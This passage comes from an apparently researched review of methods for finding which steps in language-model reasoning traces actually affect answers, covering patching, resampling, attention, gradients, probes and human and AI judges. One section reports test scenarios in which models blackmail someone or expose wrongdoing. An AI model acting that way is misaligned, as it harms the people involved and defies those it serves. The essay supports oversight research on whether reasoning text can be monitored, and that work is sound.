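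The text still says "Dorv". If the model now answers "Renn", the patched activations must have carried the new name into the answer, since a model that the patch had merely disrupted would be unlikely to produce that name. Every step in the study has a predicted answer like this, so the test is stricter than one that counts any change in the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the stated steps patched at layer 8 of 36.

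| Intervention | Answer switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random place | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

About three quarters of the stated steps were load-bearing by the patching test. That is 93% of the rate for patching the fact itself, though Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give 96%. The effect disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that later tokens read the name from the earlier layers.

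Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared editing and patching on the same steps, and found that 111 steps switched the answer only when edited and 14 only when patched. They conclude that editing overstates how much the model relies on what it writes. When the text is changed from "Dorv" to "Mulk", the model may look up Mulk's neighbour even if it had originally worked out the whole chain while processing the question and wrote "Dorv" only as a report. The edit therefore shows that the model follows the line when it changes, but not that the original answer depended on it. The gap between the tests was 20.2 percentage points for two-step puzzles and 6.6 for six-step puzzles, which fits this explanation because a short chain is easier to work out in advance.

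However, part of the gap may come from weaknesses in patching. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Names of different lengths also don't line up exactly, so some patches are incomplete. The model can't solve the puzzle without the fact in the prompt, yet patching that fact switched fewer answers than editing the step did. Qwen3-4B could therefore have relied on somewhat more than 76.9% of the steps.

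The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its stated steps less, at 54.8% overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step puzzles, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Editing gave the small model higher rates at every length, by 9 to 19 points. The study kept only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 120 of 250 for the small model and 224 for the larger one. The 29.7% figure probably comes from few puzzles, and two models from one family are too few to show that reliance on written steps generally grows with model size.

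The puzzles make a strict test possible, but they leave out the plans, doubts, repeated checks and alternative routes found in real traces. Each step names one thing that the next step needs, and the prompt requires the model to write down every step. The 76.9% can therefore differ from the shares of decorative steps on MATH without either study being wrong. Patching is also harder to use on ordinary text. To patch sentence 4 of the supplier trace, "Corvane is clearly the most reliable of the three", the analyst would need a second set of files that favoured another supplier, and would have to work out what recommendation should follow.

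### When the model settles on an answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stop the model after every sentence and make it answer. They record $p_i$, the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence $i$, and look for the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

They call this sentence the commitment boundary. Every trace has a largest rise, so the formula would return a boundary even if confidence rose gradually. But in traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change was usually abrupt. The study excluded problems the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

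The boundary often came well before the end. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of the trace, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. If the later text had no influence, errors in it should not have changed 28% of the answers. The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion, because they cut off the later text in the first condition but kept the intact earlier text in the second, so the model could fall back on correct working only when the errors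 came late.

Another check is to stop the model at the estimated boundary. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise from gpt-oss-20b's activations when the model had settled. On MATH problems, waiting for five settled readings in a row kept 98% of the full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, their usual rule of two readings saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. This drop shows that cutting even a small share of the tokens can reduce accuracy when an analyst has to guess where the boundary lies. It doesn't prove that text after the boundary was useful, because the probe may have stopped some traces too soon.

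Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. In DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, they could read the final answer from activations much earlier than a monitor could tell it from the text. The gap was larger on MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, than on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Stopping early cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire's web summary of the work, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, gives the largest reduction as 68%.

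Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the boundary's position more than difficulty did. They also found many expressions of doubt after the boundary, where the answer no longer changed. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal belief shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. The two findings about doubt can both be true despite their apparent disagreement, because a trace may contain one real change of course and several later rechecks that alter nothing. A reader can't tell from the word "wait" alone whether it marks a change of course or a recheck.

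### A failed prediction about sudden jumps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the same process without stopping the model. At the end of each step, they converted the model's activations into next-token probabilities and compared the probability of the correct answer with whether that answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", during which the internal probability barely changed.

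Li, Yang and colleagues also identified "hidden reasoning", steps where that probability jumped while the text showed no new answer. When they cut 410 traces at the jump and forced an answer, accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 16.1 points higher than after a cut at a random step. They had expected these steps to be load-bearing, so that cutting the trace there would lower accuracy.

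They suggest that a jump marks when the model settles on its answer, so a trace that ends there already contains what the model needs. To test this, they compared cuts just before and just after the jump in 73 traces. The earlier cut did 2.7 points worse than its neighbours, and the later cut did 13.7 points better. They take this as further evidence that hidden-reasoning steps are not load-bearing. It may instead be evidence that they are, because the two cuts differ mainly in whether the trace includes the jump, and including it seems to have helped. Cutting a trace at a step removes what follows but may leave the step itself in place, so it is a poor substitute for deleting that step.

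A similar problem affects their test of confabulated steps. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, but they had chosen the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, so a good result was likely anyway. Replacing a step's text is a better test. When they swapped a confabulated step for equally long text from another problem, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is within chance. It fell by 2.1 points when they did the same to a random other step. The difference supports their label, but it is small. The 2.1-point drop is small too, so few of the model's steps are vital on their own.

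The results also varied by task. On PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step instead of a neighbouring one raised accuracy on simpler deduction puzzles but made no difference on MATH problems. An internal reading that has stopped changing is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't affect the answer, particularly when the task involves long calculations or tightly linked steps.

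### Removing the ability to write a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model instead of the trace. They point out that a model may repair an edited step when it continues, and that later steps may still carry the information from a deleted one. For each step, they therefore retrain a copy of the model until it is less likely to write that step after the text that precedes it. Interventional step credit is the change in the model's confidence in its answer:

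$$c_n=\big|\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{\text{retrained}}(a_n\mid h_n)\big|$$

Here $h_n$ is the question and the trace before the step, $a_n$ is the answer that the original model gives at that point, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Neither model is given the step itself. The score measures how much the answer depends on the ability to produce the step, so it can detect a preparatory step before its content appears in the trace.

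In a test on 50 correct traces, deleting the steps with the lowest credit generally preserved accuracy better than deleting those with the lowest attention or entropy scores, especially when few steps remained. Retraining could damage other abilities, but accuracy on unrelated questions was similar whether the copy had lost a high-credit or a low-credit step. The method takes a lot of compute because every step needs its own retrained copy. Li, Bai and colleagues train a separate model to predict the scores.

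### Text the model would not have written

An analyst may replace a step with one that the model would never write, which Macar and colleagues call an off-policy edit. If the model then ignores the replacement, the analyst can't tell whether the original step was unimportant or the replacement was unconvincing. An on-policy edit uses a sentence that the model could plausibly have written at that point.

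They compared the two in test scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences into each trace meant to discourage either action, such as a doubt or an ethical objection. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

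The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how the text continued immediately after the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
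| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Sentences from the model's other traces had about as little effect as handwritten ones, so matching the model's style wasn't enough. Fitting the context seems to matter more. But in the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, so most of their weakness must have appeared later, perhaps because the model returned to its earlier plan. A resampled sentence may also contain more than the analyst intended. For example, a doubt the model writes itself might include a specific alternative to blackmail, which could account for some of the larger effect.

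This objection applies to altered numbers too. If a step is changed to read "Corvane's quote is 10% above Arden's" but the price list is in the prompt, the model may correct the error and use the right figure. The step then gets a low score because of the correction. Resampling avoids this problem, but if the model never varies a step, an analyst has to edit it. The analyst can at least try several versions and check whether the model's output mentions the error or restores the original value without comment.

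### What a "decorative" result can mean

Sometimes a model does not use a step in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which they had corrupted the earlier text and the model gave the wrong answer despite a correct self-check later on. They then shifted the activations at the self-check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of cases, showing that the check contained usable information that the model had not been using.

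In other cases, the step may have had an effect that the test missed. Two independent derivations of the same result, as in the crate budget example, both look decorative when altered one at a time. The sufficiency term catches some of these by corrupting the earlier text, but forcing an answer right after the step excludes any support that comes later. A more direct way to find such backups is to remove steps in combination until only a core set remains, which the next section covers.

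Checks that find no error are especially likely to look useless. Suppose a model rechecks its arithmetic in 100 traces and finds a mistake in five. In the other 95, the answer is the same before and after the check, so an analyst using early stopping would place the check after the point where the answer stops changing and classify it as epiphenomenal. Removing all such checks would also lose the five corrections. To judge whether checking is worthwhile, an analyst has to measure its effect over many traces, including those in which the first answer was wrong.

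A step can also affect something other than the answer the analyst forces, as sentence 7 of the supplier trace might. Scalena and colleagues warn that text after the boundary may adjust the model's confidence or help it with later questions, and their test measures neither effect. An analyst who labels a step decorative should therefore state which outcome the test measured, how the test changed the step, and whether the model was free to continue afterwards.

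## Attention, gradients and probes as cheaper signals

Resampling every sentence of one long trace can take 30 million tokens, which is too many for an analyst who has thousands of traces to check. An analyst with access to the model's weights can score the same sentences with far less compute. Attention weights come from a single pass over the finished trace, gradients take one backward pass per step, and a trained probe reads activations that the model computes anyway. None of these methods directly shows what the answer would have been without a sentence, so their value depends on how well their scores match the results of tests that do, such as resampling.

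### From token attention to sentence scores

Attention links tokens, so the analyst first has to turn it into scores for sentences. In one attention head, let $a_{tu}$ be the weight that token $t$ gives to an earlier token $u$. Bogdan and colleagues average these weights over every pair of tokens from two sentences, and then average the results over later sentences:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}\sum_{t\in S_i}\sum_{u\in S_j}a_{tu},\qquad v_j=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ge j+4}\,M_{ij}$$

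Here $|S_i|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the average attention from sentence $i$ to the earlier sentence $j$. Column $j$ of $M$ holds the attention that sentence $j$ receives, and the column mean $v_j$ is the sentence's score. The score excludes pairs fewer than four sentences apart to focus on distant links.

Some heads spread their attention over many sentences and others concentrate it on a few. Kurtosis measures the difference:

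$$K=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_j\,(v_j-\bar v)^4}{\big(\operatorname{mean}_j\,(v_j-\bar v)^2\big)^2}$$

The fourth power gives outliers a large effect. If one sentence in ten scores 0.10 and the other nine score 0.01, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five score 0.10 and five score 0.01, it is 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

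The heads behave fairly consistently. Their kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, and the scores of any two correlated at 0.60 on average. But randomly chosen heads averaged 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations. This only partly matches the resampling results, in which self-checks had low counterfactual importance.

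To test whether receiver heads affect accuracy, Bogdan and colleagues disabled some of a model's 1,920 heads and gave it 32 mathematics problems. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference. Disabling 512 receiver heads cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 control heads, matched by layer, cut it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most are the load-bearing ones.

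### Attention and causal effect

Bogdan and colleagues found that a sentence's attention score correlates only weakly with its average effect on later sentences, measured by resampling. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of 20 traces.

The relationship is consistent but weak. If both scores were normally distributed, the top fifth of sentences by attention would contain about 30% of the top fifth by effect, compared with 20% by chance. Even the top half by attention would miss more than a third of those high-effect sentences. Random error in the resampled effects lowers the correlation, so the true agreement may be stronger. The correlation is also with effects on later sentences, which can differ from effects on the final answer.

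Researchers argued about this gap in 2019, using small text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word. They also found that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen those alternative weights separately for each input instead of training a model to produce them, and that attention can provide a plausible explanation without providing the only one. A plausible explanation isn't enough to identify load-bearing steps, and the comparison with deletion is the part of the dispute that still applies.

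A sentence's position also affects its attention score, in two opposing ways. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so as a trace grows, more sentences share the same total, which lowers the scores of later sentences. But later sentences are also closer to all the text that follows them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. They found no sign that position invalidated their results, but did not correct for it beyond ignoring the nearest sentences. An analyst can guard against position effects by comparing each sentence with sentences at a similar point in other traces.

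A test on legal reasoning had similar results. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had models give verdicts on invented criminal cases, and found a correlation of 0.23 between the attention a sentence received and its causal importance. Recent sentences received the most attention regardless of their effect, and most of the important sentences received less than average. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't attend especially strongly to the important sentences either. This was a five-day project, and the attention result seems to come from a small model with ten rollouts on each of five cases, so random error alone could have hidden a stronger relationship. Averaging over whole sentences may also have hidden attention to a few key words.

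JeaniceK and colleagues also found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in the later layers. Bogdan and colleagues had found no such concentration in the same model, so the location of these heads may depend on the task or on how the analyst selects them.

The post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* tested the heads' role more directly by disabling 20 receiver heads and measuring counterfactual importance again. Plans became roughly twice as important, and calculations became less important. If plans had their effect mainly through receiver heads, disabling the heads should have made plans less important. But the test used one problem and 12 rollouts, so the margin of error on a difference in probability is up to ±0.40. The post also contradicts itself about what happened when random heads were disabled, so it is poor evidence either way.

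### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention suppression tests whether a sentence affects later ones by blocking all attention to it. Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the same trace with one sentence blocked and use KL divergence to compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. They then average the logarithm of the KL divergence over each later sentence. For 144 sentences, the model processes about 600,000 tokens, which is 2% of the number it would generate during resampling.

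The results agreed only weakly with the resampled effects of one sentence on another, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. JeaniceK and colleagues describe the agreement in the original study as high, but these figures don't support that.

Part of the reason is that the two methods measure different effects. Suppose an analyst blocks attention to the supplier trace's sentence 3, which lists the late deliveries. Sentence 4 still calls Corvane the most reliable supplier, so the model can easily predict the recommendation. Resampling from sentence 3 would let the model write a different sentence 4. Suppression therefore measures a sentence's direct effect on existing text, while resampling also includes its effect through what it leads the model to write next.

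Direct links can still help an analyst follow an argument. In the trace about the number of bits in 66666, suppression linked sentence 12, which proposes checking the answer of 20 bits, to sentence 66, which attributes the error to leading zeros. But none of the five links Bogdan and colleagues pick out involves sentence 13, the change of plan with the highest counterfactual importance.

Suppression also leaves a sentence in the text that the model can't attend to, which doesn't happen in normal use. The model's predictions might change because of that gap, whatever the sentence said. Repeated wording can also create false links. When JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences from the input, one of the notable long-range links joined two sentences that both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". Some attention heads copy whatever followed an earlier appearance of the same words,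 which could produce such a link without any reasoning.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a related method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It estimates how much each part of a trace contributes to the probability of the output after it. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of parts, so the method needs compute of the same order as suppression. Like suppression, it analyzes text that the model has already written.

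### Gradients and the core of a trace

Tests that change one sentence at a time can miss steps that back each other up, as in the crate budget example. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found this redundancy throughout their traces. Deleting or replacing a single step rarely affected whether the model could answer, so they deleted steps in combination until only a core was left.

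The remaining steps have to pass two tests. Sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct when the model has only those steps. A single sentence that gives away the answer would pass this test, so attainability checks that the steps are something the model might plausibly have written:

$$\text{attainability}(T)=1-\frac{PPL(T\mid x)-PPL(o\mid x)}{PPL(\sigma a^*\mid x)-PPL(o\mid x)}$$

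$PPL$ is perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. $T$ is the set of remaining steps, $x$ the question, $o$ the full trace, and $\sigma a^*$ the correct answer stated without reasoning. If the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5, the bare answer has 6.5 and the remaining steps have 2.5, attainability is $1-1/5=0.8$. The core subsequence is the shortest set of steps that scores at least 0.8 on both tests.

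Nikankin and colleagues apply this only to correct traces, on problems the model usually gets wrong without reasoning. They remove steps that give away the answer, then cut each trace at the earliest point where the model can answer. The analysis excludes checks after that point, so it can't show whether they were useful.

Trying every combination of 60 steps would take about $10^{18}$ tests, so they use gradients to decide what to delete. The influence of step $s_i$ on a later step $s_j$ is

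$$I(s_i,s_j)=\left\|\frac{\partial\sum_{t\in s_j}P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}}\right\|_F$$

$P_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $E_{s_i}$ holds the numbers that represent the tokens of step $s_i$ when they enter the model. The formula measures how strongly the probabilities in the later step respond to tiny changes in those numbers. The subscript $F$ means that it squares all the individual responses, adds them up and takes the square root. The search then works as follows:

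1. Start with the last step and work backwards, adding the steps with the most influence on those already chosen, until the collection passes both tests.
2. Rank the chosen steps by their average influence on later steps.
3. Delete the least influential step, and put it back if either test fails.
4. Repeat until every remaining step is needed to pass.

To find out how much the gradients help, they also deleted steps in random order. The table gives the core's average size as a percentage of the shortened trace, for two sets of math problems.

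| Model | HARP, random order | HARP, gradients | MATH-500, random order | MATH-500, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.2 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.7 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 23.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.1 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 24.1 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 18.0 |

Nikankin and colleagues say that gradients consistently give the smallest core, but a random order gave a smaller one for Olmo-3 on HARP. That exception is uncertain, because their separate step counts put the gradient core for Olmo-3 at 20.1%. In the other nine comparisons, the gradient core was only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points smaller than the random-order core. Most of the reduction comes from the repeated deletion tests, which remove at least two thirds of the steps even in a random order. The experiment is therefore better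 evidence that traces are redundant than that gradients rank steps well.

The core also depends on the order in which steps are deleted. If a trace derives a total in two independent ways, the search keeps one derivation and discards the other, depending on the order. An analyst could repeat the search in several orders and see which steps survive every time. The search tends to undervalue plans such as sentence 2 of the supplier trace, as do other tests on finished traces.

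### Probes that predict importance

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell core steps from removable ones. They averaged each step's activations over its tokens and fed the averages from every layer into a small neural network. The probes classified 80–84% of steps correctly, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the text of the steps, classified at most 60% correctly. A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so a probe could score steps while the model is still writing.

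The probes' test was fairly easy because it left out the middling cases. Steps deleted in the first stage of the search counted as removable and those in the final core as important, but steps deleted in between, which made up 40–53% of the shortened traces, had no label. Nikankin and colleagues also report each probe's accuracy at the point in training where it did best on the test steps, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. They split the data by step, so steps from one trace may have appeared in both training and testing.

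The comparison with Gemini is uneven too, because the probes learned from labelled examples and Gemini had none. Gemini was also asked about premises, specifically whether later sentences would lose their logical support, whereas the labels were based on whether the model could still answer after many deletions.

Another concern is that the probes may simply have learned to predict the gradients, which helped determine the labels and come from the same internal computation that the probes read. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. These probes were 80–83% accurate on HARP, about the same as before, and 75–80% accurate on MATH-500, 2 to 6 points lower than before. Probes trained on random labels scored 50%. The gradients therefore explain little of the probes' success, though perhaps some of it on MATH-500.

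When a second model read the first model's traces, probes on the second model's activations predicted the first model's labels as well as probes on the first model's own activations did. The second model had only the question and the trace, so the information must be in the text, even though it is hard to extract by asking a judge. This suggests a different reading from the study's title, which says that reasoning models "know" what's important. Some of the information depends on context, since accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the model read each step alone. Probing a second model could help analysts who have a raw trace but not the weights of the model that wrote it, although they would still need labels to train the probe.

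*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains probes to predict a more useful target for finding load-bearing steps, which is importance as measured by resampling. It reports "reliable accuracy" with a tiny fraction of the compute. It also argues that if activations reveal a step's importance, the measure must reflect the model's real computation. That doesn't follow, because a probe can succeed by recognising something that merely correlates with importance. For instance, Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that identified sentence types from activations fairly well, with an average $F_1$ of 0.71. Since plans and doubts tend to have high counterfactual importance, a probe that only recognised them would appear to detect importance. A fair test would compare the probe with a prediction from sentence type and position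 alone.

Probes may also fail outside the domain they were trained on. JeaniceK and colleagues trained one to detect which verdict the model was leaning towards, and it matched the forced verdict for up to 95% of sentences in new legal cases. Their probes gave mixed to poor results on other kinds of judgment. Scalena and colleagues report that their probes, which detect how far a model has got in forming its answer, did work on unseen reasoning tasks. An analyst should test any probe on traces like those it will score.

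### Screening and confirming

A signal that takes little compute can help an analyst decide which steps to resample, as long as missing some steps is acceptable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps changed the answer, roughly the 2% rate that Du and colleagues found with thinking off, and a probe correctly classifies 80% of the steps of each kind. It flags 16 of the 20, along with 196 of the other 980. Only 7.5% of the flagged steps matter, so the analyst can't tell from the flags alone which steps were load-bearing. But resampling just before and just after each flagged step takes at most 424 sets of rollouts, instead of about 1,000 for every step.

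Screening by attention looks much worse. Keeping the 20% of steps that receive the most attention would take about as much compute, but on the estimate above it would miss around 70% of the steps with the largest effects on later text. At that level of agreement, attention is more useful for suggesting examples to examine than for ruling steps out.

The analyst should also resample a random selection of unflagged steps to estimate how much a screen misses. The selection has to be large when load-bearing steps are rare. If none of 100 unflagged steps turns out to be load-bearing, the analyst can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate among all unflagged steps is below about 3%.

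The right test depends on the claim. To show that writing a step changed the answer, the analyst needs fresh rollouts with and without it, or an edit if the model always writes the same thing. Deletion is enough to show that a finished trace doesn't need a step, provided the analyst also deletes any other steps that could serve as backups. Attention suppression can't confirm either claim, because it only measures how well the model predicts text that is already there.

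A low score is never a reason to skip a passage when looking for signs of bad intent. Training probes to find the steps behind correct mathematics answers doesn't train them to flag sentence 7 of the supplier trace. A later section covers whether attention flow is related to how well overseers can monitor a trace.

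## Whether people and AI judges can pick out the steps that mattered

The simplest way to look for the steps that mattered is to read the trace or have another model read it. As with attention scores or probes, an analyst can check a reader's choices by comparing them with what happens when the model runs again without a step. In the probe study described above, a judge given only the text did poorly at telling core steps from removable ones. Two other studies test readers more directly, one with people and one with AI judges.

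### Which earlier sentence changed this one?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To find out what influenced a given target sentence, they followed three steps:

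1. Delete one earlier sentence and keep all the others.
2. Have the model write the target sentence again. The model always takes the most likely next token, so random sampling can't cause a difference.
3. Have another model rate the similarity of the old and new sentences. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counts as a change, and 8 or more as no change.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if removed. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that replaced the target after that removal.

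One problem is to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Candidate A is a remark that James is doing sprints, and B is a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint. C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and D is "First, let's understand the components here."

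The right answer is C. Without it, the model begins its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Like sentence 2 of the supplier trace, C contains no facts about the problem but affects what the model does next. Many readers would choose B because it contains the figure that the target repeats, but without B the model can still find that figure in the problem.

Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with more education or AI experience did no better, nor did those who spent longer on a question.

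Agreement between participants was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The study's abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% of 25 isn't a whole number. Random choices would get at least 10 of 25 questions right about 7% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that consensus helps.

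Readers' accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in those traces led readers to the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

### What a changed sentence shows

Levy and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental gap between how people interpret reasoning texts and how models use them, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because it measures a change in one sentence, not in the answer. Both models solved all the problems used, and the model would presumably have reached the answer of 540 metres in the James problem whichever sentence came next.

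Some of the changes are slight. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and later divided 16 by 4. When that sentence was deleted, the model began to calculate 25% of 16 using 0.25 instead. The result is 4 either way, and the new sentence mostly repeats the deleted one.

Always taking the most likely token can also turn a tiny effect into a visible change. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of starting a sentence with "Wait" and a 49% chance of starting it with "Therefore". A deletion that shifts two points from "Wait" to "Therefore" changes the sentence. If a deletion instead lowers the chance of "Wait" from 95% to 55%, the sentence stays the same, even though the effect on the probabilities is much larger.

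Something like this may have happened in a problem about discounted glasses. The model worked out a total of \$64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see," the model stated the total instead of questioning it. At least half of the participants chose a sentence that calculates the discounted price. It's hard to see how anyone could have found the right answer from the text, so low scores on such questions are weak evidence of how carefully people read.

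The test also leaves out the link between neighbouring sentences, which may often be the clearest. The sentence just before the target was never one of the options, because if the researchers had deleted it, the model would have written it again.

The study is good evidence against trusting a reader's account of how one sentence led to another, at least on easy arithmetic. It doesn't show whether people can find a text's main claim, its premises or the step that decided the answer.

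### Scoring a judge when few steps matter

Du and colleagues tested whether AI judges could identify the steps that affected the final answer. They used four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge rated a step's advantage, meaning how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the entire response, including what came after the step. The researchers compared these ratings with the consequential steps they had found by resampling.

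Accuracy would be misleading because only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a judge that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by the judge's ratings and measured precision (the share of flagged steps that are consequential) and recall (the share of consequential steps that are flagged). Flagging more steps raises recall but usually lowers precision.

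The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) combines the two in one number. It is roughly the average of the precision at each point where the ranking reaches another consequential step. Suppose a trace has ten steps, two of them consequential, and the judge ranks those two first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the area is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{4}\right)=0.75$$

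A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of consequential steps, which is 0.02 here.

Even an excellent judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some errors. To estimate a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues split the 50 rollouts at each step in half, ranked the steps using one half, and scored that ranking against labels from the other. This estimate, called a noise ceiling, was about 0.6.

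The ceiling measures how well one set of rollouts predicts the labels from another, so it isn't a strict limit. A judge that ranked steps by their true advantages could exceed it, because its ranking would have no sampling error. In one test of precision, trained models scored up to 0.64, above the ceiling of 0.57.

### Judges and trained critics

The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, which is more than three times chance but a ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23, a separate set of competition problems, it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling. The smallest judge did little better than chance on the main set.

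The judges' scores depended heavily on how Du and colleagues asked the question. The scores above come from asking judges how much a step changed the outcome. When Du and colleagues instead asked for the probability of the final answer at each point in the trace and subtracted neighbouring estimates, every judge scored at about chance, perhaps because errors in the two estimates were larger than the difference between them.

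Du and colleagues then trained critics by fine-tuning the same four models on resampled traces to predict the probability of the final answer. Subtracting the critics' estimates worked much better. The ranges in the table cover the four critics.

| Measure | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
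| Critics' precision on their top 0.5% of steps | 0.08–0.16 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.72 | about 0.6 |

A larger critic was not much better, and the smallest did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one.

These results are for responses written with thinking mode off. With thinking on, which is closer to the long traces analysts usually have to read, the critics scored only 0.037 to 0.066. The ceiling was also lower, about 0.3, because only about 0.5% of the steps were consequential. Even so, the critics were further below their ceiling than in the main test.

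Advantage may be hard to judge from a trace because it depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the trace doesn't show. A critic can learn some of a model's tendencies from its rollouts, but it still has to estimate what the model would have done on a particular problem.

Better readers may still find more in the text, as the probes on a second model did. Untrained judges improved with scale, and Du and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models as judges.

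### Why wrong answers looked easier

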